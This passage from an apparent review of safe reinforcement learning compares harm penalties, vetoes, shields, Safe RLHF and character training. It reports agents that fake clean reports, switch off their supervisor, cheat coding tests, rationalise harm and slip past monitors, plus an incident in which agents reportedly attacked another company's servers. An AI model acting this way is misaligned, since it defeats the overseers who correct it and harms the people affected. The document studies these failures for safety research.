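An agent may fail in a new environment because it can no longer get around, or it may get around well but pursue the wrong goal. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) call the second failure goal misgeneralization and produce it in several games. In their version of CoinRun, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. When they placed it at random, the agent generally ran past it to the end, still avoiding the obstacles. Going to the coin and going right had earned the same reward in training, and the agent had learned to go right, which seems easier to learn.

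In another of their games, the agent earned reward for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. It trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, so picking up every key made sense. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it still tended to collect all the keys before opening the remaining chests.

These agents had neither a harm penalty nor learned concern, but an agent with either could fail in the same way. Suppose the cat stays on a red rug throughout training. A robot that learns to avoid the rug will then never hit the cat, whether it is trained on a penalty for hitting the cat or on an estimate of the cat's welfare. In a house with no rug, it may move just as skilfully but run the cat over. Langosco and colleagues argue that such a failure can be worse than clumsiness, because the agent's skill lets it do more damage.

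More varied training can help. In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour when the coin was not in its usual place. In a maze where training placed the reward within a region around the top right corner, however, the agent kept heading for the corner unless that region was quite large. The designer also has to know what to vary, and may not have noticed every feature that matters.

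*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) offers a way to find such cases automatically. It analyses training that concentrates on regret, the gap between what the agent earned in an environment and the most it could have earned there. If the cat is off the rug in only 1% of training rooms, a robot that avoids the rug instead of the cat loses very little on average, but its regret in those few rooms is large, so the training program would choose them more often. The paper proves that an agent that nearly minimises its worst expected regret can't misgeneralise in this sense, whereas one that nearly maximises its average reward can. In randomly generated gridworlds, regret-based methods were more robust than ordinary random variation, though they did not always find the policy that the proof requires. They can also choose only among environments the simulator can generate.

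Careless habits can persist as well. Tomilin and colleagues trained robots on the task reward alone, then switched to safe training methods for the second half of training. In a task where a robot arm had to reach a target without crossing hazards, robots trained with all but one of these methods still exceeded the safety limit at the end. In another experiment, which used safe training throughout, starting on easy levels and moving up to hard ones improved results in three tasks but not in a fourth. The robots in both experiments kept learning after the change, so neither experiment shows how a fully trained agent would behave.

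### Unseen patients and extra neighbours

Some recent tests involve something closer to harming others. In *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026) trained agents to recommend insulin doses and meals to simulated people with diabetes. They used eight methods that limit harm during training, including CPO and the Lagrangian version of PPO, then tested the agents on new patients whose bodies responded differently to insulin. Agents that had stayed within their safety limits on the training patients frequently broke those limits on the new patients, across three types of diabetes and treatment and three age groups.

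Retraining the agent on each new patient would mean trial and error on a sick person. Kwon and colleagues instead added a shield, a program that checks the agent's recommendations during use. It takes the doses the agent is most likely to recommend, predicts the patient's blood glucose after each one, and makes the agent much less likely to choose doses predicted to take glucose out of the safe range. The predictions adapt to each patient's readings. If glucose falls below 60 mg/dL, the shield recommends carbohydrates and blocks insulin regardless of the prediction. The shield increased the time patients spent in the healthy range by 13–14% for agents trained with CPO and the Lagrangian version of PPO.

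The number of agents in the environment can also change. *Safe and Generalizable Hierarchical Multi-Agent RL via Constraint Manifold Control* (2026) trained groups of three agents to move among obstacles, then added more agents without enlarging the space. Of the methods tested, only the paper's own, which keeps the agents' movements within the safety constraints, remained safe as the number of agents grew.

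The blocking network, the shield and this last method all keep checking actions after training, which may explain why they worked better in new conditions. A harm penalty and Empathic DQN's imagined swap are both applied only during training. In principle, a robot could keep estimating the cat's welfare in each new room and weigh it before every move, which might give learned concern an advantage. But the estimate would come from a network that may be wrong in unfamiliar rooms, and the studies of learned concern described so far did not test this. The shield still depends on a list, because someone had to decide which glucose levels count as dangerous.

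### An experiment that could settle it

None of these studies moved a robot with a well-chosen penalty and a robot with learned concern into the same new environment. The cat's room could be extended to do this:

1. Generate several hundred rooms with different furniture, and different animals that move in different ways. Divide them into training rooms, tuning rooms and test rooms.
2. Train robots in four ways: on the task reward alone, with a harm penalty, with constrained training and with learned concern.
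3. Try the same number of settings for each method, such as ten values of c, ten limits and ten values of β. Use the tuning rooms to pick, for each method, the setting that earns the most task reward while keeping harm below an agreed level.
4. Freeze the chosen robots and measure harm and task reward in the test rooms.
5. Separately, train new robots in each test room with the settings from step 3, without tuning them again.

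Step 4 tests whether a trained robot stays cautious, and step 5 tests whether the method still produces cautious robots. A penalty could easily pass one test and fail the other. For example, a value of c that was right for the tuning rooms might be too small in a test room where the robot has more to gain, even if the frozen robot avoids cats there out of habit.

Giving both robots equal information is harder, and Bussmann and colleagues had helped each robot in a different way. A fair test would give both the same record of what happened to the animals. The penalized robot would lose reward for each recorded harm, and the empathic robot would use the record to correct its estimates. If the two then did equally well, any earlier advantage of learned concern probably came from the information the empathic robot had rather than how it used that information.

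The experimenters could then delete one type of harm from the record and see which robot still avoided it. They should try this both with harms that robots and cats share, such as collisions, and with harms that only the cat minds, such as being shut in a cupboard. Learned concern based on the robot's own experience should do better than the penalty on shared harms, but might do no better on harms that only the cat minds.

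The test rooms should also avoid repeating any coincidences from the training rooms, for instance by placing the cat somewhere other than its rug. The experimenters would need to record whether a robot that hurt the cat was otherwise doing its job well, so that they could tell a loss of caution from a loss of skill.

Luck has a large effect on training results, so experiments need several runs. Tomilin and colleagues found that the margin of error, averaged across their tasks, was about 40% of the measured score with three runs and 22% with five, and they chose to use ten. Bussmann and colleagues averaged five runs, so even a fairly large difference between their robots could have been due to chance. Measuring serious harm also takes long tests, because such harm should be rare. To be 95% confident that a robot harms the cat in fewer than one episode in 1,000, the experimenters would have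 to watch about 3,000 episodes without an injury.

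## Does either approach hold when harm pays more?

Raising the reward for a robot's task can put the robot in a new situation even if its surroundings stay the same. If a cleaning company doubled the reward for each finished floor, a harm that used to lose the robot points overall could gain it some. Balogh examines this case in the November 2026 preprint that contains the theorem about harm labels. The preprint takes up a proposal by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, that AI should relate to people as a mother relates to her child. Balogh argues that a machine would first have to learn care as a child does. He therefore trains one network, the child, under the supervision of another, the mother. He then removes the mother and raises the child's reward for its own task.

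### A glass of water or the agent's own task

In Balogh's water world, people sometimes become thirsty and ask the agent for water. A request arrives with a probability of 0.5 per step, and the agent has two steps to serve it. The water may be clean or poisoned. At each step the agent can:

- give water to one of the people
- do its own task for a reward of r
- do a faster version of its task for r + 1, which uses up the time left for any pending request
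- replace the water

Serving the right person clean water earns a token of thanks (R = 3). Missing a deadline (a lapse) and giving anyone poisoned water (a poisoning) both count as harm.

For his calculations, Balogh uses a simpler version with two people, clean water and no fast task. Suppose one step remains before a deadline. The agent can serve the request, or it can carry on with its own task and incur a penalty of c for the lapse. Either way the request is over by the next step, so the value of everything that follows, V, is the same:

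serving = R + γ·V

harming = r − c + γ·V

Harming is therefore worth more as soon as r > R + c. Balogh checked this for five penalties:

| Penalty c | Harm pays once r exceeds |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4 |
| 3 | 6 |
| 10 | 13 |
| 100 | 103 |
| 1,000 | 1,003 |

If a harm is always detected and gains the agent r − R, the agent breaks even when the penalty equals r − R. No finite penalty is large enough to deter the harm for every r. Constrained training would raise the penalty as r rose, but only while training continued.

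The result depends on letting r grow without limit. Balogh also proves that if the value of every action to the agent, before any penalty, lies between −M and M, a penalty above 2M is always enough. In the worst case, the harmful action has value M and every harmless one has value −M, so the penalty has to cover a gap of 2M. These values include later rewards, so if the reward for each step lies between −1 and 1 and γ is 0.95, they can reach 20 in either direction, and the penalty has to exceed 40.

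A designer who can cap the task reward can therefore rely on a penalty. This becomes difficult when nobody knows the cap or someone later raises it. The agent in *ROSARL* revises its estimate of a sufficient penalty as it learns, but it can base that estimate only on what it has encountered so far. In *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, a doctoral thesis on agents that follow social and legal norms, Alcaraz (2026) advises against penalties because an unbounded reward might outweigh them. Alcaraz compares this to Pascal's wager, in which an infinite reward outweighs any finite loss.

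### Multiplying the value down

Instead of subtracting a penalty, a designer could multiply the value of a harmful action by a factor g between 0 and 1, which Balogh calls a gate. This works better than a penalty in one respect, because it shrinks all the reward that follows the harm as well as the reward for the harmful step, so an agent with a higher r also has more to lose. Balogh calculates that if g is about 0.936 or lower, no increase in the per-step reward makes harm worthwhile. With g = 0.99, harm is already the more valuable choice at r = 10, at 189.56 versus 184.48.

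A one-off bonus for the harmful action is different, because it does not increase the later reward that the agent stands to lose. Harm wins if the bonus exceeds

(R + (1 − g)·γ·V)/g − r

With r = 1, that is 36 points at g = 0.5, 3,391 at g = 0.01, and about 34 million at g = 0.000001. A smaller g deters harm more strongly but never rules it out.

Alcaraz points out that if the factor is zero, a violation could spare the agent a loss, because multiplying a negative reward by zero raises it to zero. A zero factor also makes two violations no worse than one.

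### Why the veto holds

Balogh's solution is a veto. Each action has an acceptability score between 0 and 1, and the agent may choose only among actions that score at least 0.5. If no action does, it may choose only among those with the highest score. It then takes the permitted action that is worth most to it. The agent ignores the value of forbidden actions, so raising one's value from 10 to 10 million doesn't affect its choice.

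Balogh proves that if the agent's values can be any real numbers, a veto is the only rule that guarantees the agent will never choose a forbidden action over a permitted one while leaving the values of permitted actions unchanged. Other rules can give the same guarantee if they alter those values. For example, a designer could squash every value into the range between 0 and 1, then add 1 for permitted actions. Every permitted action would then score higher than every forbidden one.

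That method adjusts values the agent has already calculated. Changing the rewards that the agent adds up and averages would not have the same effect, according to a theorem in *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025). If an outcome is so bad that any chance of it, however small, outweighs any gain, no single reward number can express that preference. The agent needs two numbers, one for safety and one for its task, and compares the task numbers only when the safety numbers are tied. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, Hammond and colleagues, 2022) provides learning algorithms for rewards ranked this way and proves that they converge to the right policies. As Balogh notes, these algorithms do not guarantee safety while the agent is still learning.

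Alcaraz also keeps two sets of Q-values, one for reward and one for violations. In an invented example, a self-driving taxi has to pick up a customer on a city street where it may not stop, but there is a parking spot nearby:

| Action | Expected reward | Expected violations |
|---|---|---|
| Stop on the road | 100 | 1 |
| Drive on at 30 km/h | 40 | 0 |
| Drive on at 50 km/h | 60 | 0 |
| Drive on at 70 km/h | 80 | 1 |

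The taxi first rules out the two actions that involve a violation, then picks the better of the other two, which is to drive on at 50 km/h. With a penalty of 30 per violation, it would have stopped on the road.

### A weighted sum is also a price

Balogh does not ask whether his argument against penalties applies to agents that weigh others' welfare against their own. The extension below is my inference, not a published result.

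Suppose that harming the other gains the agent G and lowers its estimate of the other's value by D. With selfishness weight β, the agent will do harm if β·G > (1 − β)·D, or

G > D·(1 − β)/β

The right-hand side is the gain above which the agent will harm the other. Unlike a fixed penalty, this threshold rises with the estimated damage, but it has an upper limit. If the estimate always lies between 0 and 100, D cannot exceed 100. The agent will then do anything to the other for a gain of more than 100 at β = 0.5, or more than 900 at β = 0.1.

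This conclusion rests on four assumptions:

- β is fixed and above 0.
- The estimate has upper and lower limits, and they don't move when the agent's own reward rises.
- The agent's gain from harm can grow past the ceiling.
- The agent takes the option with the highest weighted sum, and no other rule removes options.

The conclusion doesn't hold for some agents because one of these assumptions fails. At β = 0, no task reward can outweigh the other's welfare, but the agent then has no reason to do its task. Empathic DQN breaks the second assumption if the designer multiplies the whole task reward, because that raises the cat's estimated value too. However, a bonus given only for harming the cat raises only the robot's own estimated value. In the earlier example with invented values, a 15-point bonus would be enough to make a robot with β = 0.5 harm the cat, if later values stayed fixed. The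 sympathy framework of Senadeera and colleagues might resist such a bonus better, because its rescaling would make the ghost's inferred loss grow with Pac-Man's bonus.

Li and colleagues' objective for medical treatment subtracts k times the harm rate from the outcome. The harm rate cannot exceed 1, so the penalty at any one step cannot exceed k. If most patients gain enough from a treatment, the agent will choose it no matter how badly the others do.

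Much learned concern has the same weakness as a hard-coded penalty, because it also weighs harm against reward, and a large enough reward can outweigh the harm. An agent could instead use its estimate of others' welfare to rule out some actions entirely. Balogh's agent does something close to this, although its scores ultimately come from a list of harms written by hand.

### How the agent learns what to forbid

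Balogh grades each outcome in advance: 1 if nobody comes to harm, 0.2 for a lapse and 0 for a poisoning. An action's score is the highest grade the agent can guarantee after taking that action, however events turn out.

Suppose the water is poisoned and two steps remain. If the agent does its own task, it harms nobody immediately, so the action's immediate grade is 1. But on the last step, the agent can then only poison the person or miss the deadline, so the action scores 0.2. The fast task also scores 0.2, and giving the water scores 0. The veto permits only replacing the water, which scores 1 because the agent can still serve clean water on the last step.

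During training, the supervising network checks each action the agent proposes. If the action is harmful, the supervisor carries out a correct one instead, and the agent's episode ends without reward, however large r is. Serving earns at least 3. When the supervisor corrected the agent but let it keep earning reward, the agent did not learn to serve. A separate part of the agent learns to reproduce the supervisor's scores, and the agent's own reward cannot alter that part.

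### What happened when the reward rose

In a test that Balogh registered in advance, the agents learned their scores from immediate grades alone. He trained them in a narrow world, then moved them to one with four people, poisoned water and new actions, where they kept learning while r rose from 2 to 6 and then to 60. The test as a whole did not pass. Two of its criteria were badly designed, partly because they did not allow for harm that no agent could have avoided, such as when an episode begins with poisoned water and one step left. After seeing the results, Balogh decided to count only avoidable harm. By that measure, four of the five agents caused none, and the fifth caused 0.199 harms per step because its scores left out later consequences. Without the veto, three of the five were still poisoning people at the end of the first phase in the larger world, even though their scores were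 correct.

Balogh then trained five agents on the forward-looking scores. He removed the supervisor after 16 updates, when the scores were accurate enough. He again moved the agents to a world with four people and raised r from 2 to 60. The veto never permitted an action it should have forbidden, and harm stayed at the unavoidable rate of 0.0118 per step.

A third experiment tested whether the scores persist after the agent learns something else. It added a second world, in which the agent drafts a reply to someone and can replace the draft before speaking. One word is harmful if spoken. Balogh trained three networks on a further task designed to make the harmful and harmless words hard for them to distinguish. A safeguard accepted each change to a network only if the network could still separate permitted from forbidden actions by a set margin. Without the safeguard, one network permitted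 18 harmful utterances, and the other two forbade every action in some situations.

With it, all 270 speech episodes ended without the harmful word. None of the 486 episodes, which include those 270, involved avoidable harm. They cover every starting situation with a pending request in worlds of two, three and four people, once for each network, and none lasts more than two actions. Balogh compared the networks with three other rules on the same 162 starting situations, with r = 60:

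| Rule | Episodes with avoidable harm | Average own reward |
|---|---|---|
| No veto | 144 | 68.67 |
| Exact veto, immediate harm only | 18 | 35.52 |
| Exact veto, later harm included | 0 | 22.73 |
| Learned veto, each of three networks | 0 | 22.73 |

All 18 harms in the second row were lapses that occurred when the agent did its own task while the water was poisoned and two steps remained. In the speech world, looking ahead made no difference. The table also shows that the agent earned about a third as much with the veto as it would have without it.

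None of these tests included an agent that used a harm penalty or a weighted sum. By Balogh's formula, a penalty of 60 would have deterred a lapse in the simplest version of the water world even at r = 60, because R + c = 63. The veto held at that reward, but the experiments don't show that a well-chosen penalty would have failed.

### False labels, hidden harm and the off switch

The veto is only as reliable as the scores behind it. Suppose a fraction f of the labels that train the scores come from a source that calls everything fine, which amounts to a label of 1. The score for a lapse then drifts towards

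0.2·(1 − f) + f

This reaches the threshold of 0.5 when f is 0.375. Poisoning starts from 0, so it takes 50% false labels to reach the threshold. In Balogh's test, the score for a lapse settled at 0.48 with 35% false labels, and the veto still blocked lapses. With 40%, the veto began to permit lapses after 27 updates. Harm became noticeable more than 100 steps later, once the agent's policy had found the newly permitted actions, so someone monitoring only harm would have noticed the fault late.

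An agent may also be able to corrupt its own labels. Balogh added an action called "hide", which gave as much reward as the fast task and made the outcome look fine in the report. An agent that learned its scores from these reports hid at nearly every step. It caused 0.264 harms per step while the reports showed none. Another agent learned from independent observations of the person's actual condition. It classified hiding as a lapse wherever hiding would leave a request unserved, and it caused only unavoidable harm. This is a small working example of the problem Byrnes describes, in which training teaches an agent to avoid getting caught. Balogh's remedy requires a sensor that the agent cannot fool.

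The veto does not protect the supervisor either. If the agent can spend one step switching the supervisor off, it can then work on its own task uninterrupted. Balogh calculates that this earns the agent more unless the reward for serving, R, is at least 0.8165 times the agent's own reward per step, r. With R = 3, the limit is r ≈ 3.67. At r = 6, all five agents that were trained by ending their episodes switched the supervisor off frequently. Switching it off harms nobody on the list, so only the reward for serving discourages it, and a higher r can outweigh that reward.

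The guarantees also require a correct model of what each action can lead to and a description of each situation that includes everything relevant. When Balogh let two people ask for water at once, scores learned for single requests permitted unsafe actions, because one remaining step is not enough to serve both people. He leaves the problem of recognising requests in ordinary language for later work.

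The preprint has a single author, Balogh, and most of its evidence comes from worlds small enough to check exhaustively. The argument against penalties is two lines long, and readers can verify it. Little evidence so far supports the claim that learned care could survive in a much larger system, as Balogh largely acknowledges.

### Shields, and what a veto costs

Researchers had used vetoes, called shields, in reinforcement learning for years. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) describes how to build one automatically from a formal statement of what must never happen. In its experiments, agents with a shield did at least as well as those without. The method's main drawback is that someone has to supply an approximate model of which actions are unsafe and when. Balogh describes his veto as a form of shielding and does not claim a new general method. His contribution is to show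 when a network can learn the shield's judgements and keep them through further training.

The original kind of shield blocks any action that could lead to harm, however small the probability. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) point out in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* that it may therefore block most actions. One alternative blocks an action only if it raises the probability of harm by more than a set factor, but the risks from several allowed actions can add up to an unacceptable level.

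Heck and colleagues prove that no shield can both keep the overall risk within a limit and leave every safe policy alone. To restate their proof with the robot, suppose a coin toss sends it to the kitchen or the hall, each room has a shortcut that is certain to hurt the cat, and the designer allows a 50% chance of harm overall. A robot that would take the shortcut in only one room stays within the limit, but one that would take it in both always hurts the cat. When the robot is in the kitchen, the shield has no information about what it would have done in the hall, so it must either block some robots that are within the limit or let through some that are not.

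Alcaraz accepts that strict priority can be too strict and suggests a tolerance margin. With a margin of 0.3, an action that earns 15 points with 0.2 expected violations beats one that earns 10 with none. An action with one expected violation stays forbidden whether it earns 20 points or 20 million. The margin therefore caps the harm that a higher reward can justify, but because it applies to each decision separately, small violations could accumulate.

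A veto also needs a rule for situations in which every option harms someone. When the water is poisoned and only one step remains, Balogh's agent misses the deadline, because missing it ranks as better than poisoning someone. Someone had to decide that ranking in advance. The agent scores each action by its effect on the person worst treated, so leaving one person without water counts the same as leaving ten without it.

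Balogh's scores also depend on the worst that could happen, however unlikely. A delivery robot that used them would stay in the depot if that were the only option with no risk to anyone. If every option, including staying in the depot, carried some remote risk of the gravest harm, all of them would score 0 and tie for the highest score. The veto would then permit them all, and the robot would choose by task reward alone.

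Mistakes in the definition of harm do more damage with a veto than with a penalty. If a designer forbids the robot to touch the cat and leaves drowning off the list of harms, the robot can't lift the cat out of a full bath, whatever reward it would earn for the rescue. With a penalty instead, a large enough reward could justify the rescue, but it could also justify an injury. A veto also doesn't protect against harms that its scores miss, which is why the learned signal of Hendrycks and colleagues prevented much less harm than their hand annotations did.

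Balogh tested whether an agent could correct a faulty rule by giving the supervisor one that was too cautious in one place and too lax in another. An agent with frozen scores retained both faults, while one whose scores kept learning from what happened to people corrected both. When the scores also learned from the agent's own reward, they lost the excess caution, but the agent exploited the lax part of the rule in four out of five runs. Freezing the scores prevents that kind of corruption but also preserves any mistakes the designer made.

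## What happens in language models?

The robot in the cat's room had to learn from its own injuries that collisions are bad. A language model, a program that learns to write by predicting text, can learn about harm from human writing. It processes so much of this writing in pretraining, the first and largest stage of its training, that it can usually explain why people don't want to be robbed or poisoned. It therefore starts later training with considerable cognitive empathy, the ability to work out how others fare. But this knowledge doesn't necessarily have much effect on what the model does.

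Harm is also harder to detect than in a simulator, which can register a collision. A language model acts by writing text or by using tools, such as commands that edit files or send messages. Advice on using stolen credit cards, for example, hurts someone only if a reader follows it. People or another model must therefore judge the text itself, and it is often a model because training produces far too many answers for people to read.

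*When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) gives some reason to doubt that knowledge of human values is enough. It tested language models in repeated games where the moral choice and the profitable choice differed. The models often failed to make the moral choice even when the prompt framed the game in explicitly moral terms, particularly when that choice meant giving something up.

### A penalty for betraying a cooperator

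In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024) used hand-written rewards to train Gemma2-2b-it, a small Google model, to act morally. They trained it on the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect in every round. Defecting always earns a player more in that round, but both players earn more if both cooperate than if both defect.

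One reward was a harm penalty. The model lost 3 points if it defected against an opponent who had just cooperated, and scored 0 otherwise. Another reward was the sum of both players' points. Other models trained on the game points alone or on the game points combined with the penalty.

Suppose each player earns 3 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 4 and the cooperator earns nothing. The table shows the model's payoff in one round, first for cooperating and then for defecting, if the opponent repeats its previous move.

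| Reward | Opponent cooperates | Opponent defects |
|---|---|---|
| Game points | 3, 4 | 0, 1 |
| Penalty only | 0, −3 | 0, 0 |
| Game points and penalty | 3, 1 | 0, 1 |
| Both players' points | 6, 4 | 4, 2 |

Defecting against a cooperator gains the model 1 point, so in a single round any penalty above 1 makes cooperating the better choice, and a penalty of 3 is more than enough. The penalty and the sum of both players' points both favour cooperating with a cooperator. When the opponent defects, the penalty no longer applies, but the sum still favours cooperation, so a model trained on the sum would let a persistent defector exploit it.

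The summed reward gives both players equal weight, as a selfishness weight of 0.5 would. It is still not learned concern, because the program gives the model the opponent's actual points instead of making the model estimate them. But the study tests both a harm penalty and a reward for the other player's welfare in the same language model, which is rare.

Tennant and colleagues then tested the trained models on four games they had not seen, each with its own table of points for the players' moves. Some of the moral strategies carried over to several of these games. The experiment tested how trained agents behave in new environments, but not whether the same recipe works for training new agents. The environments were also quite similar, since all were short text games with two moves. A model that cooperates in all of them might still do harm in a different setting, such as by deleting a stranger's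 files.

In one experiment, a model was trained to play selfishly and then given a moral reward, which made it abandon the selfish strategy. This is encouraging for designers who want to correct a model, but a later reward might remove moral behaviour just as easily.

### Replacing the list with a learned judge

A rule about defecting is easy to write for a game with two moves, but nobody could list every harmful sentence, so researchers train a model to recognise harm from examples. The best-known method is safe reinforcement learning from human feedback (safe RLHF), which Dai and colleagues introduced in 2023.

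Ordinary RLHF trains a reward model to predict which answers people prefer, then trains the language model to earn a high score from it. Safe RLHF separates helpfulness from harm. People compare pairs of answers and say which is more helpful and, separately, which is more harmful. The helpfulness comparisons train the reward model, and the harm comparisons train a second model, the cost model. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) describes the standard assumption behind the harm comparisons. If two answers have costs c₁ and c₂, then

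probability that people judge the first more harmful = 1/(1 + e^(−(c₁ − c₂)))

An answer whose cost is 2 higher than another's should therefore lose the comparison about 88% of the time. Adding 5 to every cost would leave all these probabilities unchanged, so comparisons alone can't show which answers are acceptable. To fix the zero point, the designer needs other information, such as labels marking individual answers as safe or unsafe.

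*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) describes the rest of the method as constrained training with a self-adjusting penalty. Helpfulness replaces the task reward, and the limit applies to the average cost of the model's answers. Training also discourages the model from drifting too far from its original behaviour.

As with the robot that worked fast one day in five, a limit on the average cost can still allow serious harm. If the limit is 0, nine answers with a cost of −2 each offset a tenth with a cost of 10. A limit on every possible answer would prevent this, but *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO* notes that it is hard to enforce with neural networks. Another method, RAD, constrains the whole distribution of costs, according to *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026).

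Even the average is uncertain, because the program estimates it from a sample of answers. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) therefore trains against a pessimistic version of the limit, then runs a safety test before accepting the model. The paper reports that this produced safe models with high probability. However, its plot of the test results uses the paper's own cost model to classify answers as harmful. If that model misses a type of harm, neither the training nor the plot will show it.

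Safe RLHF is an active area of research, but some of the experiments are small. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used Safe RLHF to test whether a new algorithm converges, training the language model Pythia-70m with an existing cost model. Going by the models' names, the cost model had about 100 times as many parameters as Pythia-70m. Other papers change how harm is penalized. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* proposes a fixed penalty in place of the adjustable one, while *Safe Inference-Time Alignment* leaves the language model unchanged and balances helpfulness against harm as the model writes each answer.

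A cost model saves the designer from having to list harms, but it isn't learned concern in the full sense, because it predicts whether people would call an answer harmful, not how the answer would affect a particular person. Its predictions also depend on who compared the answers and which answers they saw.

### Teaching a character and then rewarding the opposite

Developers also train models to have a consistent character, which they describe in a document often called a constitution. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (Khursheed, Morris and Roger, 2026) tested whether such a character survives later training that rewards the model for breaking its rules.

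The researchers started with gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI with 20 billion parameters, and wrote three constitutions with the same five rules. The model should avoid harm, be honest, never game an evaluation, favour America and prefer six listed cheeses to six others. The last two rules were useful because the original model had no such preferences, so any change had to come from training.

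The character training had three stages:

1. The model trained on about 25 million tokens (short pieces of text) from invented documents that described how it behaves.
2. It trained on good answers to questions where the rules applied, mixed with maths and coding problems.
3. It went through 60 steps of reinforcement learning. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, gave an answer 1 point if it was helpful and broke no rule, and 0 otherwise.

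Khursheed and colleagues then rewarded the models for answering harmful requests, but only when the request was rewritten as a maths problem. A judge gave each answer up to 1 point for completeness and usefulness. If the request was in plain English, the training program made the score negative, so a full answer lost a point.

The negative score acted as a harm penalty only for plain requests, and the original model learned almost exactly this distinction. After the training, it still refused nearly all plain requests but gave harmful answers to the mathematical versions much more often. Harmful answers also became somewhat more common when requests were rewritten as programming tasks, which the training had not included.

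### How much did the character help?

To measure harm, Khursheed and colleagues used 313 requests that had not appeared in training. The models answered each one three times, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated the harm that each answer would enable:

| Rating | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 1 | Little or no harm |
| 2 | Minor misconduct that can be undone |
| 3 | Serious crime without violence, or damage to particular people |
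| 4 | Help with violence, or with harming many people |
| 5 | A catastrophe |

A request counted as harmful if its three answers had an average rating of at least 3. This rule can hide an occasional terrible answer, since ratings of 5, 1 and 1 average only 2.3.

Before the harmful training, the original model gave harmful answers to 8.1% of the mathematical requests, and each character-trained model did so for at most 1.4%. After 60 steps, the rates were 82% for the original model and 60% for the character-trained models. After 120 steps, the rates were about the same, so character training had slowed the change but not stopped it.

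Khursheed and colleagues also rewarded the models for harmful answers to the mathematical prompts and for following the constitution on the others. This slowed the change further, but the character-trained models still reached 65% after 120 steps. Putting the constitution back in the models' context afterwards didn't restore their refusals either.

Even the delay may have had little to do with harm, because a model whose constitution left out the rule against harm resisted for about as long as the others. The character training may simply have moved the models further from the behaviour the new reward favoured.

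The character did change the models' reasoning, which they write out before they answer. In 92% of the character-trained models' harmful answers, the reasoning included an argument that the rules did not apply, compared with 34% for the original model. In one example, a model described a shiv, a makeshift knife, as "just a small weapon", and in another, a model noted that credit card fraud isn't lethal. The models had evidently kept the rule through training, but they interpreted it so narrowly that it no longer prevented the harm.

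Khursheed and colleagues call this motivated reasoning and suggest that a monitor could look for it during training. They also think rewards for misbehaviour could be one factor in recent incidents where models broke rules they knew. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's agents attacked the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although they had written in their reasoning that the attack was out of scope.

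### Cheating on coding tests

In a second experiment, Khursheed and colleagues trained models on programming tasks whose tests could be passed by cheating. They then measured cheating on new tasks whose tests contradicted the instructions, so only a cheating program could pass. On one set of these tasks, the original model's cheating rate rose from 3% to 38%. The character-trained models also learned to cheat, even though one of their five rules forbade it.

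In some runs, about a quarter of the training consisted of questions about the constitution, including some about gaming a metric. The models trained on these questions gave good answers in conversation but cheated no less on the coding tasks.

On simpler writing tasks, the character-trained models still cheated about half as often as the original model. They also mostly kept their preference for the listed cheeses. The harmful training increased the original model's lying on a separate test but barely increased theirs. The trained character therefore lasted best where no training had rewarded the opposite behaviour.

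In one of the two coding tests, three different monitoring models caught fewer of the character-trained models' cheats than of the original model's. The character-trained models seemed to cheat on tasks where cheating was harder to spot. The training gave no reward for escaping these monitors, so this may be a side effect of which tasks the models still did honestly, though it resembles learning to avoid detection instead of harm.

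Character training also had the side effect of making two of the models more likely to take harmful actions, despite their rule against harm. Khursheed and colleagues ran a test in which models could, for example, leak confidential documents to an outsider. Before any harmful training, the original model took harmful actions in 2.4% of samples, while the two character-trained models did so in 6.5% and 9.6%.

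All these results come from one model family at one size, with one run of character training per constitution. The harmful reward was also deliberately artificial. A quarter of the prompts in each step were harmful requests in mathematical form, which a developer would be very unlikely to include by accident.

### How close is this to learned concern?

Character training resembles learned concern because the designer describes a general way of behaving and relies on the model to recognise new cases. The rule against harm explicitly applies regardless of how a request is worded, but the models later learned to make exceptions based on wording.

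The models earned a point for answers that conformed to a document. Nothing in the training estimated how a victim would fare, and no weight like 1 − β determined how much the victim's welfare should count. The models may have learned to care about people, or only to produce answers the judge approved of.

The two approaches also store caution in different places. In Empathic DQN, the designer sets β in the code, so a reward for harming the cat can outweigh the cat's interests but cannot change β. A character-trained model's caution is in the network, so any later training can change it. Balogh's agents kept their judgements of harm in a separate part that their own reward could not alter, but this experiment had no such part.

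The three constitutions differed in how they justified their rules. One gave no reason, and another told the model to follow the rules because the constitution assigned them. The third derived the rules from loyalty to America, on the grounds that the country's lead in AI depends on other countries trusting its models. After the harmful training, the three models were about equally harmful.

This appears to conflict with *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Kutasov and colleagues found that explaining the reasons for good behaviour mattered more than showing examples of it. They also reported that the effects of this kind of training persisted through later reinforcement learning. Khursheed and colleagues suggest that the effects may have persisted because later training did not reward the opposite behaviour.

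The choice of reason may also matter. National advantage is a rather indirect reason not to help a thief, and the constitution mentioned potential victims mainly as fellow Americans. The experiment therefore can't show whether a model taught to care about the victims themselves would have resisted longer. It also didn't compare character training with a harm penalty, because no version applied such a penalty to the mathematical requests.

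### What the laboratories report

Developers now train models as agents that write code and use computers for hours at a time, and a typical side effect of this work is a deleted file. OpenAI has reported that its coding models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they came across a user's edits. While training GPT-5.3-Codex, released in February 2026, it therefore had a simulated user make conflicting edits as the model worked, and rewarded the model for not reverting them.

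This is a reward for restraint, not a penalty for damage, but the two can be equivalent. If the simulated user makes edits in every episode and the reward for leaving them alone is b, then

task reward + b·[edits kept] = task reward + b − b·[edits reverted]

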